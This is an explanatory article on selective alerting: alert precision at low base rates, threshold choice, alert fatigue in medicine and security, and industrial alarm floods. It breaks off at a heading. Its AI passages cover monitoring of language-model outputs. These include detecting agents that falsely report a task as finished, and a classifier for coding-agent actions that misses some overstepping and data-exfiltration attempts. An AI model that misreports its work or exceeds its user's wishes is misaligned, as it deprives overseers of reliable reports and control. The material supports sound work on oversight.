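# Selective alerting: directing reviewers to the cases where an AI system is likely to be wrong

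## What monitoring systems flag, and why most alerts about rare errors are false

Selective alerting means drawing a person's attention to some of the cases an automated system handles and letting the rest pass. It matters wherever a system produces more output than anyone can check. For example, a hospital may run a prediction model on every patient on its wards, or a company may use a language model to answer thousands of customer questions a day. The person responsible for the results has time to look closely at only a small part of them.

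In selective alerting, a monitoring system examines a stream of cases, such as patients, questions, transactions, or tasks that a software agent has carried out. It usually gives each case a score, which should be higher when something is wrong. If the score passes a threshold, the system raises an alert, meaning any signal that directs a reviewer to the case. Otherwise, the case is called a silent case. The reviewer, who can accept or change the AI system's output, works through the alerts in the time available. The outcome is whether the output proves right or wrong. Sometimes this is known only long afterwards, and for many silent cases nobody ever finds out.

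The simplest monitoring systems, such as the basic industrial alarm, use no model. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, describe this alarm as a binary aid that stays silent while a measured value is in its normal range and sounds a tone or shows a red light when the value leaves it. Noisy data and technical limits cause such devices to sometimes miss critical events and sometimes give false alarms. A monitoring system that scores a language model's answers also makes both kinds of error, and the arithmetic below applies to it too.

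### Alerts about the world, warnings about an answer, and abstentions

A model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can produce three signals that are easy to confuse.

"This patient may have sepsis" is an alert about the world. The event it flags is the disease, so the alert is false if the patient does not have sepsis, and the sensible response is to examine the patient.

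The warning "this prediction may be wrong" concerns a possible mistake by the system itself, so it can accompany a prediction of "no sepsis" as well as one of "sepsis". The reviewer has to redo the judgement, perhaps by looking for a laboratory value that the model lacked. Much recent work on language models concerns warnings of this type. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), on financial question answering, treats the task as triage, in which scarce human review should go to the answers most likely to be wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looks for "false successes", runs in which an AI agent reports that it has finished a task when it has not.

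A model abstains when it gives no answer. It might give no estimate for a patient because half the vital signs are missing, for example, which leaves the reviewer nothing to check. If the hospital then passes the case to a clinician who decides it, that is a deferral. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, uses the term more broadly. It defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query but places it on a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty, and it counts "I can't answer, but I suppose..." as partial abstention. The narrower sense is more useful for designing a review process, because an answer given with doubt may still sway the reviewer.

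These distinctions affect what the absence of an alert means. If the sepsis model raises no alert about a patient, it has in effect predicted "no sepsis", and that prediction may be wrong. If a second component checks the model's predictions and raises no warning, that is evidence that the prediction is sound. A nurse who confuses the two will assume that the prediction has passed an error check when the system has no such check. The two signals also have different base rates, since the share of patients with sepsis differs from the share of patients whom the model misjudges. They overlap when a sepsis alert is false, because the false alert is itself a model error that a good error check would catch.

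### The arithmetic of rare errors

Four quantities describe how a monitoring system performs on a stream of cases. For warnings about a system's answers they are:

- The **base rate**, *b*: the share of all cases that are errors.
- **Sensitivity**, *s*: the share of true errors that raise an alert. Other literatures call it the hit rate or recall.
- **Specificity**: the share of correct outputs that raise no alert. Its complement, *f*, is the false-alert rate, the share of correct outputs that raise one anyway.
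- **Alert precision**: the share of alerts that point to a true error, which medicine calls positive predictive value.

The same definitions apply to alerts about events in the world, with "events" in place of "errors". Sensitivity is how often the system flags a case that contains an error, and specificity is how often it doesn't flag a case without one. Precision is how often a flagged case contains an error, which is what a reviewer looking at an alert needs to know.

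Bayes' rule connects the two directions, and counting is enough to derive it. Among *N* cases there are *bN* errors, and *s·b·N* of them raise an alert. There are (1 − *b*)*N* correct outputs, and *f*·(1 − *b*)·*N* of those raise an alert too. Precision is the true alerts divided by all alerts, and *N* cancels:

precision = *s·b* / (*s·b* + *f*·(1 − *b*))

In this invented example, an AI system produces 10,000 outputs a day, of which 300 are wrong. The monitoring system catches 80% of the errors and also flags 10% of the correct outputs. The right-hand column of the table shows the same monitoring system once the AI system makes only a tenth as many errors.

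| | 300 errors a day (3%) | 30 errors a day (0.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts on wrong outputs | 240 | 24 |
| Alerts on correct outputs | 970 | 997 |
| All alerts | 1,210 | 1,021 |
| Alert precision | about 20% | about 2.4% |
| Silent cases | 8,790 | 8,979 |
| Errors among silent cases | 60 | 6 |

When 3% of outputs are wrong, about four in five alerts from a detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity are false. Out of every 100 outputs, the detector flags an average of 2.4 of the 3 wrong ones and 9.7 of the 97 correct ones. An alert multiplies the odds of an error, which are set by the stream's error rate, by the detector's ratio of sensitivity to false-alarm rate, *s*/*f*. That ratio is 8 here, so odds of 3 to 97 become 24 to 97.

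When the base rate falls tenfold, precision falls by nearly as much. The number of alerts drops only from 1,210 to 1,021, but the reviewer now has to open about 42 cases to find each error, instead of five. Improving the AI system therefore makes an unchanged monitoring system look worse. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes this situation in a commercial product. The education company MagicSchool runs 21 automated evaluators, language models that grade the outputs of its AI tools. Once real failures were rare, false positives became the evaluators' main type of error. Even a 1% false-positive rate was enough to overwhelm the analysts who reviewed the flags.

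Raising sensitivity does little to improve precision. In the 0.3% stream, a monitoring system that caught every error but still fired on 10% of correct outputs would have a precision of 2.9%. To get back to 20%, the false-alert rate has to drop from 10% to about 1% with no loss of sensitivity. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same point about software that detects break-ins to computer networks. He supposed a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 are suspect. Even with perfect detection, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 leaves a third of the alarms false. Cutting detection to 70% lowers precision only from about 66% to 58%, whereas raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%. Axelsson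 acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions, but the conclusion that false alarms are the limiting factor holds for any plausible values as long as intrusions stay rare. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, reached the same result for cars, where a sensitive warning with few false alarms per uneventful mile can still be false most of the times it sounds.

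People tend to misjudge such cases because they neglect the base rate, an error psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Test sets encourage this error because they often contain as many bad cases as good ones. On such a set, the detector in the invented example would have a precision of 89%, compared with 41% at a base rate of 8%. A precision figure is therefore of little use to a buyer unless the base rate is given with it. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predictive monitoring with language models, accounts for this by restating each model's precision at a base rate of 8%, which it takes from the rate of malicious user queries as the closest available proxy.

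The rarer errors are, the more likely it is that a case without an alert is correct. About one unflagged case in 147 is wrong in the 3% stream, and about one in 1,500 in the 0.3% stream. Some of this reliability comes from the low base rate, since at 3% even a broken monitoring system that never raised an alert would be right 97% of the time. Manzey and colleagues point out that operators can learn from experience roughly how often an alarm is true and how often the absence of one is safe, but not the underlying hit and false-alarm rates. A reviewer who has opened forty cases to find one error has correctly learned that most alerts are false, and the likely result is alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alerts because they are numerous, repetitive or irrelevant.

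### Where to put the threshold

The 80% and 10% in the example correspond to one possible setting of the alert threshold. Signal detection theory, the standard account of decisions made on noisy evidence, distinguishes two factors that determine such a pair of numbers.

Suppose a monitoring system gives each output a score, with higher scores for more suspicious outputs. The scores of wrong outputs and correct outputs form two humps when plotted on the same axis. If the score is any good, the hump for wrong outputs sits further to the right, but the humps overlap because some correct outputs look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. The distance between the two peaks, in units of the humps' common spread, is called *d′* ("d-prime"). It measures discrimination, which is how well the score separates wrong outputs from correct ones. The system raises an alert when a score is above a threshold.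 Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but misses more errors, so reducing both requires a score with a higher *d′*.

If both humps are bell curves of equal width, *d′* follows from the two rates: it is *z*(*s*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For 80% and 10% that gives 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. Holding *d′* there and sliding the threshold produces other monitoring systems from the same score, again with 300 errors in 10,000 outputs:

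| Setting | Sensitivity | False-alert rate | Alerts a day | Alert precision | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 95% | 32% | about 3,350 | 8.5% | 15 |
| As in the example | 80% | 10% | 1,210 | 20% | 60 |
| High threshold | 42% | 1% | 223 | 57% | 174 |

The best row depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual formula. Each of the four possible results (an error caught, an error missed, a needless alert, a correct silence) has a value. The expected value of a threshold is the sum of those values, each weighted by how often its result occurs at that threshold, and the best threshold has the highest sum.

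For a single case, the formula implies that an alert is worthwhile when *p* times the benefit of catching an error exceeds (1 − *p*) times the burden of a needless review, where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong. Suppose that catching an error is worth 20 needless reviews. Then any case with more than about a 5% chance of being wrong deserves an alert, and the threshold in the middle row of the table is almost exactly right. The low threshold would be right if a caught error were worth about 110 needless reviews, and the high one if it were worth about two. Low precision therefore doesn't prove that a system is badly designed. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, note that designers typically choose low thresholds because they consider a miss worse than a false alert.

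A weakness of this calculation is the assumption that the reviewer treats the 1,210th alert with the same care as the first. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the automated monitor and the person as one system. Both watch noisy, partly overlapping evidence, and the person looks more closely after an alert. They found that the best threshold for the monitor alone is not the best for the pair. The pair's performance depends heavily on how the person divides attention, and they concluded that designers should consider the operator's workload when setting the threshold.

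### The design problem

Reviewers' time often determines the number of alerts before anyone has considered costs. If the reviewers in the example can open 500 cases a day, the system can send them the 500 with the highest scores. Even with a perfect detector, at most 60% of those alerts can be real errors if the stream contains 300 errors, and at most 6% if it contains 30. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports its results for a fixed alert budget. When its detector flagged the top 10% of agent runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of the flags were false alarms, which implies that about 7% of all runs were false successes.

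One way to allocate the review budget is to pick the cases most likely to be wrong, which requires a usable signal of doubt, such as a confidence score. However, the most likely errors may be trivial or impossible for the reviewer to fix. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on how much harm an error would do, whether a reviewer could do anything about it, and what resources the review would take.

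Someone also has to decide when alerts appear and what they contain. An alert can reach the reviewer with the system's answer, or only after the reviewer has judged the case independently. It can be a simple flag, a probability, or a pointer to the doubtful part of the output. Another decision is what people who rely on the system should conclude when there is no alert, since 60 of the 8,790 cases without one are wrong.

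## Why reviewers stop responding to alerts

At least three processes can make people respond less to alerts. Overload happens within a single encounter, such as when a doctor opens a patient's record, sees several alerts at once, and has too little time or attention to pick out the one that matters. Desensitisation takes weeks or months, as the same alert appears so often that people stop noticing it, even if it is usually right. Discounting is a judgement about how much effort alerts deserve, and someone who has found nine in ten to be false has good reason to put less effort into the next one.

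Showing fewer alerts at once should relieve overload, and retiring an alert or changing its appearance should counter desensitisation, but reviewers who discount alerts will respond more only if a larger share of them are true. The three processes also change response rates in different ways. Under overload, the response rate falls as the number of alerts per encounter rises. Under desensitisation, it falls in the months after an alert's launch, even if the alert remains equally accurate. Under discounting, it rises and falls with alert precision. In practice the three are hard to separate, because systems that send many alerts tend to send the same false ones repeatedly.

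### Response rates follow alert precision

When people respond less to alarms because earlier ones were false, psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, interrupted students during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students showed probability matching, meaning that the share of alarms they responded to was roughly the share that were true. The rest responded to nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

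Matching is understandable, but it misses most of the errors the system flags. In the invented example of the previous section, 1,210 alerts a day contained 240 real errors, a precision of 20%. If a reviewer opens 20% of the alerts and can't tell real errors from false alarms beforehand, they open about 242 and find about 48 errors. The monitoring system caught 80% of the day's 300 errors, but the system and reviewer together catch 16%. If catching an error is worth 20 needless reviews, as that example assumed, the reviewer should have opened every alert.

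The cry-wolf effect is weaker when people can check whether an alarm is true. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants. When participants could not verify alarms and at most half of the alarms were true, most participants left a significant number unanswered. Access to the underlying data greatly reduced this effect, even when checking took effort, but the benefit depended on how many other tasks participants were doing at the same time. Discounting and overload therefore interact, because a busy person has less capacity to find out which alarms need a response.

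The cry-wolf effect was largely absent in a field study of air traffic control. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed 495 alerts that warned controllers of two aircraft getting too close. Nearly half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that controllers ignored true alerts or answered them late. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. They could see the traffic on their own displays, which fits the laboratory result about checking. A reviewer of AI outputs is worse off if verifying an answer means redoing the work.

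### People miss rare errors even when they look

A reviewer can also examine a case and miss the problem, which is more likely when problems are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

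Experts show the same prevalence effect in their normal work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's regular screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, with cancer in half of them, they missed 12%.

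In signal detection theory, most of this effect seems to be a change in threshold, with little change in *d′*, the measure of how well someone distinguishes targets from non-targets. People who rarely find anything start to require more evidence before reporting a find. This is sensible for most cases, but it makes them more likely to miss the few that matter.

For selective alerting, the relevant prevalence is the share of errors among the items sent to the reviewer, which is alert precision. A filter that raises this share from 3% to 20% should therefore make the reviewer better at spotting errors, as well as saving time. This extrapolates from image searches, and searching a scene for a knife differs from checking a paragraph for a false claim. But it gives a second reason, apart from motivation, to expect poor results from low-precision alerts.

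### Where the 49–96% figure comes from

Most of the field evidence on alert fatigue comes from medicine, and much of it concerns prescribing. When a doctor enters an order, the software compares the drug with the patient's other drugs, allergies and kidney function, and interrupts with an alert if it finds a conflict. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Papers often repeat that clinicians override 49% to 96% of such alerts.

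The range comes from *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of 17 publications, nine of which gave override rates. The review covered several kinds of drug alert, and its literature search ended in 2004. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review published in December 2025, instead attributes the range to a "landmark study by Phansalkar et al." and applies it only to alerts about drug interactions.

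The full text, which is also a chapter of van der Sijs (2009), *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, shows that the two ends of the 49–96% range are override rates for particular kinds of alert, not typical rates for whole hospitals. The 96% comes from medium-severity interaction alerts in one American primary-care study. The 49% comes from alerts about definite drug allergies in a Boston teaching hospital, where overriding rose from about 50% to 75% within five years. Some results fell below the range. Doctors at one hospital overrode only 27% of the most serious overdose alerts, and a Canadian study reported 35% for interaction alerts.

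Newer figures are mostly at or above the top of the range. At two Saudi hospitals, software produced about 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million drug orders, and staff overrode 95% of the alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Inpatient staff received 323 alerts per 100 drugs ordered. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) examined all 101,492 allergy alerts that prescribers at a large Alabama hospital received in 2023. The prescribers overrode 98.9% of them.

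### Overload against desensitisation

Any of the three processes could produce high override rates. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) is one of the few attempts to distinguish overload from desensitisation. It used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York. The records contained about 1.27 million clinical reminders, such as a prompt to offer a flu vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts.

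The researchers reasoned that if overload was responsible, clinicians should accept fewer alerts when they had more work, more complicated patients, more alerts per encounter or a larger share of uninformative alerts. They could not judge a million alerts by hand, so they treated an alert as uninformative if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. These repeats made up about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts.

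For reminders, the results were mixed but informative:

- With each additional reminder per encounter, a clinician's acceptance rate was 30% lower.
- With each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats, acceptance was 10% lower.
- The number of patients or encounters per year made no detectable difference.

The 30% is a relative drop, large enough to cancel the benefit of the extra reminder. Suppose a clinician receives three reminders per encounter and accepts 20% of them, which is close to the median in this study. She acts on 0.6 reminders per encounter. With a fourth reminder, her acceptance rate would fall to 14%, and she would act on 0.56. This assumes that the extra reminder causes the drop, which an observational comparison between clinicians cannot establish. The study also found that clinicians who received more drug alerts per encounter accepted more of their reminders,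 not fewer. Ancker and colleagues suggest that some unmeasured feature of the patients, such as taking many drugs, may explain this.

The researchers learned much less from drug alerts. The median clinician accepted almost none of them, so acceptance could hardly fall.

To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues looked for new reminders whose acceptance started high and then declined. Only six reminders had enough data. Acceptance fell after an early peak for one of them, a flu-vaccine reminder, probably because patients seen late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. The researchers concluded that their data did not support desensitisation, but six reminders are weak evidence against it. They also cite an earlier study in which response to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

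The two hypotheses are also harder to separate than they look. The study counts repeats for the same patient as a source of overload because clinicians must spend effort dismissing them. But a clinician who dismisses the same message about the same patient for the fourth time could equally be desensitised to it, or could have correctly decided that nothing has changed. If clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its later repeats. If they accepted it the first time, they still overrode 52%. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. The study best supports the practical conclusion that repeats are common and clinicians mostly ignore them, whichever mechanism is responsible.

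Interviews provide some of the detail missing from the logs. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. Some doctors described not noticing alerts at all. Others recognised an alert by its layout or a keyword and dismissed it without reading the rest, which many of them considered efficient and not tiring. They found it tiring to puzzle over alerts that were wordy, ambiguous or hard to act on. A fast dismissal can therefore be a sign of either fatigue or competence, and so can a long pause.

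The doctors complained about repetition, irrelevance and several alerts arriving at once, which agrees with the findings from New York. They seldom blamed the total number of alerts. They also named causes that alert logs don't record. New doctors watched senior colleagues click alerts away and learned to do the same. When an alert went to a whole team, nobody felt responsible for it. One doctor said they had been more careful for a while after making a mistake, then returned to the old habit. These are self-reports from a small group that the researchers recruited partly through their professional networks, so they show how fatigue can arise but not how often each cause operates.

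### A month of alarms in intensive care

Bedside monitors in intensive care sound an alarm when a heart rhythm or vital sign looks wrong. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five units with 77 beds at a San Francisco hospital during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

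Four nurse scientists then used heart tracings, blood-pressure waveforms and medical records to classify 12,671 alarms of six types that the hospital considered important enough to be audible. They judged 88.8% to be false. The false-alarm rate ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm, to 97% for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow one.

A single patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the monitor's leads, produced 5,725 of the classified alarms, or 45%. This makes the 88.8% figure slightly less representative of the typical patient. Even if all of this patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

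True alarms were often useless as well. Excluding one patient whose implanted device corrected each episode, the nurses confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous heart rhythm. Only 12 of these episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which treatment guidelines call for action. In other cases, staff had not adjusted the monitor to the patient. One patient with a long-standing irregular heartbeat set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, many because the patient's heart rate hovered around the hospital's default limit of 130 beats per minute.

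Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded, so they documented the conditions for fatigue but not whether it occurred. They illustrate its consequences with a death at another hospital in 2010. A patient's monitor had raised several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and no one working on the unit recalled hearing them.

Portable monitors seem to be spreading the problem to ordinary wards. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a March 2026 review, covers 48 studies that examined alerting. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, such as interruptions and extra work, and 14 reported positive ones.

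### Many overrides are correct

A doctor may be right to override an alert. The patient may have taken the drug for years, the alternative may be worse, or the allergy record may be out of date. If 95% of alerts were useless, a 95% override rate could reflect perfect judgement. In their 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues warned that only unjustified overriding is a problem. In one study they covered, expert reviewers agreed with the doctor in 95.6% of cases where the doctor had overridden a valid alert.

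Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, collected 23 studies, many of which had pharmacists or doctors judge a set of overrides. The ranges across studies are wide:

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
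| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

The share of drug-interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across studies. Judges within a study agreed closely, so random variation in their verdicts can't fully explain that range. Hospitals use different alerts, and each research team wrote its own criteria for an appropriate override. The figures for allergy alerts are more consistent and suggest that most of those overrides are sound. The figures for kidney-related alerts are more worrying, because in some studies most of the overrides were mistakes.

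*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 cases in which clinicians overrode drug interaction alerts, at primary-care practices affiliated with two Harvard hospitals. It judged 68% of the overrides appropriate, but the other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so it doesn't represent doctors in general.

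The reasons doctors enter when they override an alert are poor evidence of whether the override was justified. AHRQ PSNet's *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (2011) summarises a study in which 53% of prescribers gave no clinical justification for overriding alerts about critical interactions. In Alabama, the most common entry was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", but physicians there told Masud and colleagues that they often pick a meaningless reason, such as the software's default option.

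A better test is whether clinicians treat good alerts differently from bad ones. At one New York hospital in the 2006 review, doctors overrode 68% of all alerts about doses for patients with kidney disease but 48% of the correct ones, so they were evidently reading at least some of them. In Alabama, by contrast, prescribers overrode 98.9% of allergy alerts about mild reactions and 98.5% of those about potentially life-threatening ones. They overrode 98.9% when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of it. If prescribers had judged each alert on its merits, these gaps should have been larger. They seem to have discounted allergy alerts as a class, which may be right nearly every time and still leave the rare true alert with almost no chance of being read.

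### What hospitals have tried

Severity tiers present dangerous drug interactions differently from minor ones. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, compared two academic hospitals whose software used the same interaction database. One hospital sorted its alerts into tiers and blocked orders with the most severe interactions, while the other showed all alerts alike. Doctors complied with 29% of alerts at the tiered hospital and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, compliance was 100% and 34%, but the 100% was a result of the block. For moderately severe alerts, compliance was again 29% and 10%, which is better evidence that tiering affects attention, though the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

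Severity labels alone may do less. Van der Sijs added the level of seriousness to the text of interaction alerts at a Dutch hospital and found that doctors were better informed but overrode the alerts more often. The additional overrides are not necessarily a failure, because an alert labelled as minor is easier to dismiss. A hospital therefore cannot judge tiers by the total override rate.

**Interruptive and passive display.** An interruptive alert stops the user until they respond, while a passive one appears as an icon or a line of text that the user can overlook. Making minor alerts passive reduces interruptions but may also make the alerts ineffective. Lo, Matheny and colleagues (2009), in *Impact of Non-interruptive Medication Laboratory Monitoring Alerts in Ambulatory Care*, tested passive reminders for doctors to order blood tests when prescribing certain drugs. Doctors ordered the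 tests in 41% of cases with the reminder and 39% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The Australian doctors told Newton and colleagues that they missed passive alerts more often than any other kind.

The hard stop, which a doctor cannot click away, is the opposite extreme. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, ran a randomised trial of a near-hard-stop alert against combining the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers ended the trial early because four patients had received needed treatment late. Forcing compliance removes alert fatigue, but it also removes the reviewer's judgement, so any remaining false alert can do harm.

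**Filters that use the patient's history.** A filter can suppress an alert when the patient's record shows that it doesn't apply. The allergy alerts in Alabama look well suited to such a filter. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest fired because the drug belonged to a related class or group. In 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% the patient had received it after staff recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues estimate that a filter based on past tolerance could safely remove 52% to 70% of the alerts.

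They have not tested such a filter, and a record that a nurse gave a drug does not prove that the patient tolerated it. Removing every alert about a previously administered drug would also have left about 30,000 alerts in 2023, and prescribers had overridden 98.8% of those too. The filter would save a lot of clicking, but response to the remaining alerts would improve only if prescribers noticed the change and stopped overriding out of habit. Prescribers elsewhere may behave differently. In an outpatient study, *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, the odds that a clinician accepted an interaction alert were only 3% as high if the patient had already received the drug. Those clinicians were clearly using the patient's history themselves, so a filter would mostly have done sorting that they were already doing.

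When a children's hospital switched off irrelevant drug interaction alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, according to Ancker and colleagues. The pharmacists responded to only a slightly larger share of alerts, but they may have saved a lot of time. Other alerts need repair because they fire at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a prompt to verify a new patient's home medications. It appeared whenever a physician opened the task before the pharmacist had finished their part. Routing alerts to other staff can also help. Van der Sijs proposes sending a doctor's low-urgency alerts to a pharmacist or nurse, who can check them once a day.

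Nearly all of these results concern clicks rather than harm to patients. Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, reviewed literature up to March 2024 and found no multi-site randomised trial of tiers, mandatory justifications or machine-learning filters with harm from drugs as the main outcome. Hospitals know fairly well how to show fewer alerts, but they mostly have to infer whether patients are safer as a result.

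### Security analysts and coding agents

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for break-ins, have a similar problem. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 analysts and interviewed 21. The analysts described many alerts that led nowhere. They considered most of these "benign triggers" rather than malfunctions, meaning that the software had correctly detected an activity with a legitimate explanation in that organisation, such as an administrator running an unusual but authorised program. These alerts resemble allergy alerts for drugs the patient tolerates, and they suggest the same remedy, giving the filter more information about local context. The study relies on analysts' own accounts, so it is better evidence that the same conditions exist in security than that analysts' responses to alerts declined.

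Individual users of AI coding agents also face this problem. These agents edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, and by default they ask permission before actions that could do damage. Each prompt is an alert, and the user is the reviewer. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its agent Claude Code approve 93% of these prompts, and it warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

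The objection about correct overrides applies equally to Anthropic's approval rate, which corresponds to a hospital's override rate. If 93% of the proposed actions were harmless, a careful user would approve 93% of them. To show fatigue, one would need to know how often users approve the harmful actions, which Anthropic's figure doesn't include.

Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a classifier, a second model that decides whether an action may proceed. Reading files and editing within the project need no decision. For riskier actions, a fast check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check that writes out its reasoning re-examines whatever the fast one flags. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. The user hears about refusals only after three in a row or 20 in a session.

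Anthropic tested the two checks together on several sets of actions. They wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from real use. They let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of the user's system. The 17% is only about nine actions, so the true rate could be considerably lower or higher. Even with so low a false-alert rate, if one action in a thousand overstepped the user's wishes (an invented figure), only about one block in six would be justified. The agent handles most blocks itself, so false ones use computing time and cause detours instead of taking the user's attention.

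Whether the classifier is safer than asking the user depends on how many of the same 52 actions the user would have approved. A fatigued user might have approved all of them, while an attentive one might have stopped more than the classifier did.

Experienced users had begun to abandon step-by-step approval before auto mode existed. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Fatigue alone would not explain this increase. These users may have stopped judging each action in advance and started watching the work instead, stepping in when something looked wrong.

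## How industrial plants limit alarms

Since the 1990s, refineries, chemical plants and power stations have tried to cut the number of alarms that reach their control rooms, and industry bodies have published the methods as standards. A control-room operator runs part of a plant by adjusting valves and pumps from a console. Every alarm, even a true one, takes attention away from that work.

### How alarms multiplied

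Until the 1970s, operators worked at panels that showed everything at once. ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021), a practical guide from a maker of control systems, says engineers had to justify each alarm because it took up panel space and engineering time. Computerised control removed this restraint because engineers could now add an alarm by changing a setting. Control Global's *How to succeed at alarm management* argues that making alarms easier to add made plants safer but also relaxed engineering discipline. One offshore platform's control system had more than 10,000 individual alarms, according to OE Digital's *Cause for alarm*.

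The best-known accident involving too many alarms is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm had disturbed the refinery that morning, but the operators kept one unit running. In that unit, the control valve on a vessel's outlet was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into the vessel and overflowed into the pipework that carries waste gas to the flare. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, there were 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, which would have required the two operators to deal with one every 2.4 seconds.

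Alarms were only one of the causes. HSE's case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and the attempt to keep the unit running. The operators' screens gave no overview of the process, which made the alarms harder to interpret. Fewer alarms might have helped the operators notice that liquid was accumulating, although the valve would still have been closed.

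Alarm floods still happen. On 20 September 2022, a vapour cloud ignited at the BP-Husky refinery in Ohio, fatally injuring two employees. The US Chemical Safety Board counted 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before the fire and found that they contributed to delays and errors in the operators' response (*U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*). Alarms peaked at 281 in ten minutes, according to AIHA (2024), an association of workplace-health professionals.

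### An alarm must call for a response

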